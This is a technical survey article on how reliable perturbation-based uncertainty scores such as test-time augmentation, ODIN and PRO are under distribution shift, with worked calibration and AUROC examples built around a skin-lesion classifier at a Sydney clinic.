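# How reliable perturbation-based uncertainty signals are under distribution shift

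## What the signals are and what reliable means

A perturbation-based uncertainty signal, or perturbation signal, is a number that estimates how far to trust a single answer from a trained model. Computing it involves altering the input in ways that should not change the right answer, running the model on each altered copy, and calculating the uncertainty from the outputs. Photographs can be flipped, slightly rotated, cropped or changed in brightness, and questions to a language model can be reworded. The uncertainty is low if every copy produces the same confident answer, and high if the answers differ or the confidence drops on some copies.

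In a case from *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration* (Hekler, Brinker and Buettner, 2023), a clinic in Sydney wants to use a classifier that sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles. Its developers trained it on pictures from a hospital in Barcelona, where the cameras and image processing are different. For each new patient, the clinic can run the classifier on the original photograph and on a few copies, some turned by several degrees and others slightly enlarged or brightened. Turning a picture of a melanoma by ten degrees doesn't change the diagnosis, so a large swing in the output points to a weakness in the model.

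The classifier already attaches a probability to its answer, but the clinic would want another number because that probability is least trustworthy where the clinic most needs it. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Hekler and colleagues note that neural networks typically stay overconfident under such a shift, even after their developers have corrected the confidence on familiar data. Whether altered copies do any better has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what "better" means.

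### Where several predictions can come from

An ordinary network gives one output for one input. Any method that looks for disagreement has to get its extra predictions from somewhere.

Test-time augmentation (TTA) gets several predictions by running a trained model on altered copies of the input, then combines the outputs. The two most natural scores are averaged confidence, which is the probability of the predicted answer after averaging over the copies, and spread, which is how much the outputs differ between copies. A deep ensemble instead gets its predictions from several networks trained separately from different random starts. Bayesian methods sample the weights, the learned numbers inside a network. Monte Carlo dropout does this by switching off random units on each run, and variational inference by drawing from a learned probability distribution over the weights.

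Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, contrasts dropout, which disturbs the weights, with TTA, which checks whether a prediction survives changes to the input that shouldn't matter. For example, a blood vessel in a picture of the retina is still a vessel when the picture is turned upside down. Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, also treat TTA as a kind of ensemble, but over data rather than models. TTA is practical because it works on any existing network. An ensemble of five models requires five training runs, whereas running TTA on a photograph and four altered copies requires only five passes through a single network.

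### Kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" covers several rather different situations, and a score that works in one may fail in another.

Often, as with the Sydney photographs, the input still belongs to a class the model knows, and only its appearance has changed. Corruptions such as blur and sensor noise have this effect. A change of equipment or procedure has a similar effect, even when nothing has gone wrong. *Benchmarking common uncertainty estimation methods with histopathological images under domain shift* (Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues, 2022) describes how microscope slides of tissue vary between clinics because the clinics stain them differently and scan them on different machines.

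Separately, a model may be given images of subgroups that rarely or never appeared in its training data, even if the images are technically perfect. For example, it may have learned the class "ape" from some species and then receive a photograph of another. The skin classifier may receive a picture of a form of melanoma, or from a group of patients, that hardly appeared in its training data. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, call this subpopulation shift, and warn that other authors use the same term for a change in how often each category occurs.

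Other inputs belong to none of the model's classes. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that tells cats from dogs, for which a blurred dog is a shifted input but a bird is outside the domain. Some of these inputs resemble the known classes more than others do. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues, a classifier of apes and bears receives a meerkat, which is also an animal, and then a house number. A standard classifier has no output for "none of these", so it must divide its probability among the classes it has.

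Researchers use "out-of-distribution" loosely. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) applies it both to blurred images of known objects and to images of unknown ones. The narrower sense, an input with no applicable answer or from a plainly different source, is more useful because it marks a limit on what anyone can measure. A blurred melanoma image has a correct label, so researchers can count errors. For inputs outside every class, Ovadia and colleagues could only look at how confident the models were.

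Papers on these methods also sort uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph is too dark to diagnose from. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when the training images included no examples of a certain kind of lesion.

Under shift, whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty can depend on where the data come from, which the usual definition leaves out. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data come from one place and have coin-flip labels, while the label at a second place depends on a hidden bit. More data from the first place gives no information about the bit, but one observation at the second reveals it. Similarly, more photographs from Barcelona may not reduce a model's uncertainty about Sydney. Published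 definitions of epistemic uncertainty also disagree. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed its options to "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if the term means disagreement among plausible models, but close to minimal if it means the number of plausible models left. It therefore seems safer to judge a score by how well it performs in use than by whether it is called epistemic.

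### Three jobs for one score

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 lesions it marks "80% melanoma" turn out to be melanomas, so a dermatologist can read the figure as a probability.

Misprediction detection means ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones. Selective prediction relies on this ranking, because the system answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and refers all other cases elsewhere. For example, if a clinic can have an expert re-examine one picture in five, it needs a ranking rather than a probability. The classifier's errors should be near the top of the uncertainty list so that the expert spends time on those pictures.

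A third user might want to flag unfamiliar inputs, such as an uploaded photograph of a shirt button.

A score can do any of these without doing the others. Maganti points out that calibration is a match that holds on average over many predictions, while a decision to refer a case depends on that case. Jaeger and colleagues argue that anyone who only filters by a cut-off does not need calibration, since they can choose the cut-off on labelled data to discard, say, a fifth of the cases. That is right if the labelled data resemble the data in use, but under a shift they no longer do. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees under unknown shifts remain an open problem.

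Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors. The classifier may get a Sydney photograph right and an ordinary Barcelona photograph wrong. A clinic worried about errors would then want the score to flag only the Barcelona photograph, but a test for unfamiliarity rewards it for flagging only the Sydney one. Jaeger and colleagues object to research that claims to detect a classifier's mistakes but tests only whether it can detect unusual data. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise recommends studying error detection in isolation, because neither of the other tasks is a dependable proxy for it. An unfamiliar input is certain to produce an error only when it belongs to none of the known classes, since any answer is then wrong.

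### The measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the commonest measure of calibration. The procedure sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

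Here $N$ is the number of predictions and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. Zero is the best value. The result depends on the number of bins $M$, which researchers choose. Hekler and colleagues use 20, while *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses 10, so values from different papers are hard to compare directly.

A worse defect of ECE is that it can be zero even when the predictions give a dermatologist no information about individual patients. Suppose that one lesion in five at the clinic is a melanoma, and that a program reports "80% harmless" for every photograph without analysing any of them. All its predictions land in one bin, with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.80, so its ECE is zero. Ovadia et al. and Conde et al. both give this warning about forecasts that repeat the base rate.

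On a finite sample, an uninformative forecast can have a lower ECE than the true probabilities. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) give an example in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, where people's true probabilities of some condition all differ and lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for everyone gets an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If another forecaster reports each person's exact probability and every distinct forecast forms its own group, each group holds one person, whose outcome is 0 or 1, so the gap in every group is at least one third. Wider bins reduce this error but never bring it below that of the constant forecast. Replacing all the forecasts with their average cannot raise the measured error, because overestimates in one bin then cancel underestimates in another.

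The Brier score is harder to cheat. In the version that Conde and colleagues use for the predicted answer alone, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j - o_j)^2$$

where $p_j$ is the confidence in prediction $j$, and $o_j$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Ovadia and colleagues give its decomposition: uncertainty, minus resolution, plus reliability. Uncertainty is the variability of the outcomes themselves. Resolution is credit for separating cases that turn out differently, and reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration. A blanket forecast escapes the penalty but earns no credit. (There are also versions that add up squared errors over all the classes, with or without dividing by the number of classes,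 so Brier scores too are safest to compare within one paper.) The price of combining these things is that a single Brier score does not show whether a method owes its result to good probabilities or to good separation.

The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Tao and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half, 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every confidence doesn't change the AUROC. The same calculation can measure how well the scores separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, so "an AUROC of 0.85" is ambiguous without the pair of labels it refers to.

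AUROC can also be misleading for TTA. Averaging over altered copies of an input can change the model's answers, and therefore which answers are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues explain that a method that alters the classifier also changes the set of errors it is scored on detecting. It could add many obvious mistakes, detect them all, and get a higher AUROC even though the system is worse.

The accuracy-reject curve guards against this. It plots the accuracy of the remaining predictions as the most uncertain ones are removed, 1% at a time. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) proposed it for classifiers that may decline to answer, with medical data in mind. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on all predictions, so extra mistakes lower it from the start. It rises if the uncertainty score is useful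 and stays flat if the score is random. Mehrtens and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it, where higher is better. Jaeger and colleagues plot the error rate instead, so lower is better.

### A worked example

A classifier with ten classes might make 1,000 predictions. Half have confidence 0.99 and are right 70% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.80 and are right 30% of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.29 and 0.50, each with weight one half, so the ECE is 0.145 + 0.25 = 0.395. These confidences are very poor estimates of the probability that a prediction is right.

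The confidence scores still rank predictions usefully. The high-confidence half contains 350 of the 500 correct predictions and only 150 of the 500 wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the two tie with probability 0.42. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. If the operator refers the less confident half to a human, accuracy on the remainder rises from 50% to 70%.

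Two other ways of labelling the same predictions are useful for comparison. One replaces 0.99 and 0.80 with the observed accuracies, and the other gives every prediction 0.50.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.395 | 0.377 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 for every prediction | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

Relabelling fully corrects the calibration but doesn't change the ranking. The constant forecast has a better ECE and Brier score than the original score, but it doesn't help decide which pictures an expert should see.

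None of these figures measures how the score behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the classifier is given 1,000 pictures from outside all ten classes and assigns half of them a confidence of 0.99 and the other half 0.80, just as it did with the familiar ones. The AUROC for telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones is then 0.50, which is no better than chance. The original score is unreliable as a probability, moderately reliable for choosing which familiar pictures to re-examine, and not at all reliable for detecting pictures that belong to none of the classes.

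## How a score is computed from altered copies of an input

Before the Sydney clinic can use altered copies, it or its supplier has to choose which alterations to allow, how strong to make them, how many copies to draw and which formula turns the outputs into one number. Two groups that both report "TTA uncertainty" may therefore have computed quite different things.

### Choosing the alterations

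Engineers averaged predictions over altered images to gain accuracy before anyone used the copies to estimate uncertainty. That idea took hold in medical imaging. Ayhan and Berens tried it in 2018 on photographs of the back of the eye, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, gave it a mathematical form. They start from the thought that a scan is only one of many that the machine could have produced of the same patient:

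$$X = g_\beta(X_0) + e$$

Here $X_0$ is the underlying image in some standard position, $g_\beta$ is a transformation such as a rotation by an angle $\beta$, $e$ is noise, and $X$ is the scan that the network receives. Nobody knows $\beta$ and $e$ for a particular scan. The program therefore draws plausible values at random, undoes them to get one possible $X_0$, runs the network on that, and repeats. (The networks in this work traced the outlines of brains and tumours, so the program also had to rotate each outline back to fit the original scan.)

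The alterations should therefore be strong enough to cover the variation that could have arisen when someone took the picture. A fetus can lie at any angle in the scanner, so Wang and colleagues drew rotations from the full circle. A skin lesion has no right way up either, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, which changes the correct answer.

In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) used microscope slides to look for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six fixed alterations to ordinary photographs and retinal scans.

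| Source | Runs per image | Alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 for flat slices, 40 for 3D scans | Flips, any rotation, scaling by 0.8 to 1.2, slight noise |
| Pocevičiūtė and colleagues | 50 | Flips, quarter turns, scaling by 0.8 to 1.2, changes in colour, brightness and contrast, noise, blur |
| Hekler and colleagues | 5, including the original | Flips, rotation up to 10°, zoom up to 1.1, slight changes in brightness, slight warping |
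| Kalita and Singh | 7, including the original | Rotation by 2°, brightness and contrast times 1.1, slight noise, slight blur, JPEG compression |

The number of copies is rather loosely justified in these studies. Wang and colleagues stopped at 20 and 40 because the accuracy of the outlines levelled off there, but the uncertainty estimates may not have settled by then. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues chose 50 to match the number of runs they gave Monte Carlo dropout.

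The strength of an alteration is also hard to judge by eye. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, Kalita and Singh found that JPEG compression changed the pixels about half as much as the brightness adjustment did, yet it changed the predicted class for 21.7% of images, against 2.8% for brightness. On retinal scans only 28 pixels wide, the two-degree rotation left every image unchanged, so that run added no information. Strengthening all six alterations over five levels lowered the AUROC of their combined consistency score for detecting errors from 0.903 to 0.755, while that of the model's plain confidence on the unaltered image stayed at 0.920. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) similarly warns that very strong alterations, though useful in training, may not improve accuracy at test time as reliably as flips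 and crops.

### Averaging probabilities or raw scores

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates these scores and rescales them so that they add up to one. The program can average the copies' outputs after this step or before it. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* describes averaging probabilities as the standard form of TTA. For $T$ copies, with $p_{t,c}$ the probability that copy $t$ gives to class $c$, the average is

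$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{t,c}$$

Hekler and colleagues average the logits instead and apply the conversion to probabilities afterwards.

Suppose three copies of a photograph give melanoma probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.70, and averaging the logits gives 0.74. With probabilities of 0.999, 0.3 and 0.1, averaging the probabilities gives 0.47 but averaging the logits gives 0.78, which changes the diagnosis. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 is about as large in logits as the step from 0.50 to 0.91, so one copy with an extreme probability can outweigh two with less extreme ones.

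Averaging logits gives extra weight to copies with extreme confidence, which helps only if that confidence is meaningful. *HEDGE* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated images, averages logits because softmax squeezes large differences in raw score into probabilities close to 0 or 1 and can hide disagreement. But a network under distribution shift is often overconfident, so the extra weight may go to the wrong copy. Hekler and colleagues cite a theoretical result that averaging logits reduces a classifier's variance, though lower variance does not by itself make the resulting confidence right.

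Direct comparisons of averaging probabilities and averaging logits give conflicting results. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021) reports somewhat better performance from averaging probabilities, with a smaller difference when the test images were augmented too. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that averaging logits was most accurate and averaging uncalibrated probabilities was worst, but it combined different networks, whose confidence may be on different scales. Copies of one image all pass through the same network, so the 2021 comparison seems more relevant here.

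Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) found in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* that TTA can turn many correct predictions into incorrect ones even when overall accuracy rises. A clinic could avoid this by taking the diagnosis from the original photograph and using the altered copies only to compute the uncertainty.

### Averaged confidence, entropy and spread

Averaged confidence is the largest of the averaged probabilities, $\max_c \bar p_c$. The simplest measure of spread is the variance of one class's probability across the copies:

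$$\text{Var}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_{t,c}-\bar p_c)^2$$

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is divided among the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same amount. The entropy of the averaged probabilities, or predictive entropy, is

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c}\bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum for two classes is 0.693.

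Predictive entropy can be high for two reasons. Each copy may give a doubtful answer, or the copies may give confident answers that conflict. The following decomposition separates the two:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t) + I$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual outputs. The remainder, $I$, is the mutual information, which measures how much one would learn about the predicted class from knowing which copy the model had received. It is zero if all copies give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, because the average of differing distributions has more entropy than the distributions have on average. This holds only when the program averages probabilities. If it averages logits instead, the same formula can give a negative value.

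The probabilities for the three copies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The entropies of the individual outputs are 0.325, 0.500 and 0.673, which average 0.499. The mutual information is the difference between the entropy of the average and the average entropy, which is 0.111 when calculated before rounding. The table compares this photograph with three others whose copies all agree.

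| Melanoma probability on each copy | Averaged confidence | Variance | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.047 | 0.611 | 0.499 | 0.111 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |

The photographs in the top two rows have the same averaged confidence, even though the model's confidence varies across the altered copies of only one of them. Spread distinguishes those two photographs, but it is zero both for a diagnosis with 0.95 confidence and for one with 0.55. A clinic that sent the photographs with the largest spread to an expert would therefore give the 0.55 case low priority. Because averaged confidence and spread measure different things, evidence that one is reliable doesn't show that the other is.

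Predictive entropy belongs with averaged confidence. With two classes both depend only on the average, so they rank photographs identically. With three or more they can part: averaged probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.673, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have 0.950. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also propose a "sample mean uncertainty" for two classes, $1-2(\bar s-0.5)^2$, where $\bar s$ is the average tumour probability. That too is averaged confidence in another form. (They give its range as 0 to 1, but the formula as printed cannot go below 0.5, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

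Wang and colleagues use "entropy" for a different quantity, which measures how much the labels vary across copies. They record only the label that each copy receives and compute the entropy of the label frequencies. If two copies are labelled melanoma and one is not, the entropy is 0.637 nats. If all the copies receive the same label, it is zero, however low the model's confidence in each label was. For tumours they also use a measure that a doctor might find easier to read, the standard deviation of the tumour's volume across the copies divided by its mean.

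Kalita and Singh measure spread in two further ways. Label stability is the share of altered copies that keep the original label. With six alterations it can take only seven values, so many predictions tie. Confidence deviation is the average change in the top probability, whichever class is on top. If the prediction changes from 90% melanoma to 90% harmless, the confidence deviation is zero. Their consistency score averages the two measures after reversing the second so that high values mean stability.

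They also test whether the choice between confidence and spread matters in practice. On 14 networks trained for CIFAR-10, with ordinary test images, plain confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.939 for confidence averaged over flipped and slightly shifted copies, 0.904 for the consistency score and 0.781 for label stability. The last two were computed from the six other alterations, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. For a separate group of 13 models, they scored TTA copies both ways. Averaged confidence only matched plain confidence, at 0.865, and label agreement reached 0.742. At least on familiar data, averaging confidence over the copies seems to detect errors better than measuring their disagreement.

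In Bayesian methods that compare predictions from different sampled weights, researchers commonly interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. That interpretation does not automatically apply to altered copies of an input, because they all go through the same weights. In *VALUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) note that some studies have claimed test-time augmentation (TTA) captures aleatoric uncertainty and another has claimed it captures epistemic uncertainty, all without quantitative evidence.

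### Changes guided by the gradient

The alterations described so far imitate things that can go wrong when taking a photograph. A related family of methods instead calculates a tiny change for each image to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The best-known is ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*.

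ODIN first runs the classifier and notes the top class. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would make the classifier more confident in that class. It moves each pixel a small fixed distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;\tau)\bigr)$$

$S_{\hat y}$ is the confidence in the top class after dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$, often as high as 1,000. ODIN alters the image to raise this confidence, because Liang and colleagues observed that it tends to rise more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. ODIN then runs the classifier on the altered image $\tilde x$ and rejects it as unfamiliar if the new confidence is below a threshold. An attacker trying to fool a network can use much the same calculation to alter an image so that confidence in the right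 answer falls.

The false positive rate is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar images through. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped images from TinyImageNet, ODIN lowered this rate to 4.3%, from 34.7% with plain confidence. Adjusting the temperature and changing the pixels both contributed to the drop. In a harder case, with a hundred familiar classes and resized rather than cropped images, the rate fell from 82.2% to 44.3%.

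To get these results, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset and used them to choose among ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$. They report that the choice of tuning dataset made little difference. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) questioned tuning on unfamiliar images, since nobody can list in advance every strange image that a deployed system will meet. They instead select the $\varepsilon$ that raises confidence most on familiar images, which requires no labels. However, their method also redesigns the classifier's final layer, which requires training.

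In 2025, Chen, Yeh and colleagues reversed ODIN's approach in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, PRO, changes the pixels in several small steps to lower the confidence and keeps the lowest value it finds. The idea is that confidence in a familiar image is harder to lower. They compared the methods on a standard CIFAR-10 network with six unfamiliar datasets, including CIFAR-100, whose pictures look similar but belong to other classes.

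| Method | False positives, CIFAR-100 | False positives, average of six | AUROC, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 53.1% | 37.2% | 0.898 |
| ODIN | 77.0% | 63.8% | 0.863 |
| PRO with plain confidence | 38.2% | 31.4% | 0.901 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 37.6% | 27.5% | 0.922 |

ODIN does much worse here than no perturbation. Chen and colleagues explain that it raises the network's confidence on unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones, while confidence on the familiar images is already near the maximum. Even on TinyImageNet, ODIN raised the false positive rate from 43.3% to 75.4%. The network and image preparation differed from the original work, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but ODIN's early success did not carry over to this setting.

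On average, PRO did worse on this network than a method that compares an image with stored training images, but it did better than that method on a network built to withstand corrupted images. Most of PRO's advantage disappeared on ImageNet, a far larger collection with a thousand classes. Chen and colleagues found that with more classes, the same perturbation also shifts the network's confidence on familiar images more, which removes the contrast that PRO relies on.

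Some newer methods alter the network's internal representation of the image instead of its pixels. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a single small change in the layer before the output and reports leading results on several benchmarks, with consistent gains on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, move the representations of medical images along directions associated with each class and measure how far the prediction shifts. *VMF-GOS* (2026) still uses ODIN's step, but then computes a different score. All of these methods need access to the inside of the network, so a clinic with a locked commercial product can't use them, though it can still rotate a photograph.

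### What "training-free" means

People often call these methods training-free. For ordinary TTA, this is true only in the sense that the network's weights don't have to change, and the method may still need labelled data.

Some methods use labelled examples to choose the transformations. Hekler and colleagues kept default settings throughout, but Kalita and Singh tested several strengths and used a separate calibration set to select one, which was the weakest in 40 of 42 runs. *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* (2026) describes other methods that search for the best set of alterations or learn a weight for each. The threshold for referring cases to an expert also depends on labelled examples.

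Recalibration also needs labelled images. Hekler and colleagues pass the averaged logits through a calibrator, a function that corrects the final confidence. The simplest calibrator is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single fitted number. For the skin classifier, they set aside 1,000 labelled photographs from the same sources as the training data and fitted the calibrator to single, unaltered images. In use, the calibrator receives logits averaged over altered copies of images from another hospital, so its correction may no longer be the right size.

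The score also depends on how the network was originally trained, even when computing it requires no retraining. Wang and colleagues trained their networks with the same alterations that they later used for testing. A network that has never encountered a rotated image may handle rotation poorly, and its outputs would then vary for reasons that have little to do with the patient. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 add-on detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and shows that the training strategy affects detection performance. Higher accuracy on familiar images did not reliably bring better detection.

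Altered copies also add computation, because the model needs one full pass for each copy. The 50 copies that Pocevičiūtė and colleagues used take ten times as many passes as their ensemble of five networks. The seven passes in Kalita and Singh's method made classification 8 to 15 times slower on a laptop graphics processor. ODIN needs two passes and a gradient calculation. Ordinary altered copies can run in parallel on suitable hardware, but PRO has to finish each step before it can calculate the next.

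## What the score measures and which errors it misses

The Sydney clinic can rely on spread only if it tends to be large when the classifier is wrong. For small alterations, a short calculation gives a formula for spread that has no term for whether the answer is right.

### Spread as local sensitivity

A photograph is a long list of pixel values $x$, and the classifier computes from it a probability of melanoma, $f(x)$. An alteration adds a small change $\delta$ to the pixels. The gradient $g$ lists how fast the output rises as each pixel value increases, so for small changes

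$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + g^{\top}\delta$$

The first term is the same for every copy, and only the second adds to the variance. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the changes, which records how much the alterations vary each pixel and which pixels they vary together. Then

$$\text{Var}[f(x+\delta)] \approx g^{\top} S\, g$$

*Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) applies the same rule to explanations of a model's output, which have many components instead of one. If the perturbations add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel, the formula for a single output simplifies to $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient.

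Spread therefore measures how sensitive the output is around one photograph, and only to the kinds of change made in the copies. Suppose the probability of melanoma rises by 0.01 for each degree of rotation and by 0.005 for each 1% of added brightness. If the copies vary independently in both, with standard deviations of 5 degrees and 10%, each alteration contributes 0.05² to the variance, for a total of 0.005 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. Suppose also that the probability falls by 0.03 for each 1% of added blue, and that the Sydney camera adds 10%. That shift lowers the probability by 0.3, but blue adds nothing to the spread because the copies don't vary in blue.

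The formula is only a rough guide for flips and large rotations, because they aren't small changes. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the next term of the expansion, which depends on the output's curvature. At a local peak of confidence the gradient is zero, so any spread comes from curvature.

### When sensitivity and error go together

Sensitive predictions should be wrong more often, because a slight change can push photographs near the boundary between two classes across it, and classifiers most often get these photographs wrong. But the classifier's plain confidence already shows how near a photograph is to the boundary.

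Kalita and Singh define the margin as the gap between the two highest logits. They prove that altering an image can change its predicted class only if the original image's margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the change in the logits. Altered copies can then add information only if, among images that start with the same logits, the logits of misclassified images change differently from those of correctly classified ones. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted the images from 84 runs into ten groups by margin. Within the groups, the size of the change separated right predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

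Kalita and Singh's consistency score did better where something had corrupted the confidence itself. On images with added noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. A score based on blurring alone reached 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended partly on the noise. But the clinic would have to know that its images were noisy. When Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence, the gain was 0.13 if they fitted the combination on labelled images with the same corruption, but 0.002 if they fitted it on the other families of corruption and tested it on noise.

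In one case involving language models, sensitivity does better than plain confidence without any such fitting. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds slight random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word inside the model, and measures how much the log-probability of each generated word varies. In a logic puzzle about players swapping positions, the model wrongly concluded that Claire was now "left" midfielder. It gave "left" a probability of 0.773, which fell to 0.696 in a perturbed run. A later sentence began with "At", which had a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would have worked equally well, and the perturbation hardly changed that probability.

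Token probability alone would flag the harmless "At" before the mistaken "left". In a test on 300 responses to maths problems by a Llama model, each containing a mistake, each method could flag a tenth of the response. Random perturbation located the first wrong step 40% of the time, compared with 19% for the lowest token probability. But a low probability in text often reflects a choice between synonyms. A classifier with two diagnoses doesn't have that problem, so perturbation's advantage may not carry over to the clinic.

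### Confident errors with almost no spread

Spread can vanish when the model is very confident, whether or not it is right. A two-class classifier converts a logit $z$ into a probability with the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and nearly zero when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. If the alterations move the logit with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the probability is about $0.5\,p(1-p)$.

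Suppose a patient has a melanoma and the classifier wrongly favours "harmless". The logit for "harmless" is 1 on a photograph from a Barcelona camera, but different colours push it to 6 on one from the Sydney camera.

| Logit for "harmless" | Probability of "harmless" | Slope | Spread | Averaged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.098 | 0.721 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 | 0.9972 |

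The shift has made the error worse but cut the spread about 80-fold (about 65-fold without the straight-line approximation). A clinic that refers every photograph with a spread above 0.05 would catch the error in Barcelona and miss it in Sydney. Averaged confidence fails too, since it rises from 0.72 to almost 1. Counting changed labels doesn't help either, because at a logit of 6, a copy would have to move the logit by twelve standard deviations to change the diagnosis.

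The spread of the logits doesn't shrink in this way and could be measured instead, but it is 0.5 in both rows, so it doesn't distinguish them. Movement in the logits also had an AUROC of only 0.515 in the margin test.

It is less clear how often a real shift does this. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that it must eventually happen in ReLU networks, a common type of classifier, as the value of one input feature keeps growing. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. As the feature grows, the input ends up in a single region and stays there, while the logits go to plus or minus infinity. The probabilities settle at fixed values, and their gradient shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that every logit in that region responds to every feature, which can fail where a boundary between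 classes runs parallel to a feature's axis.

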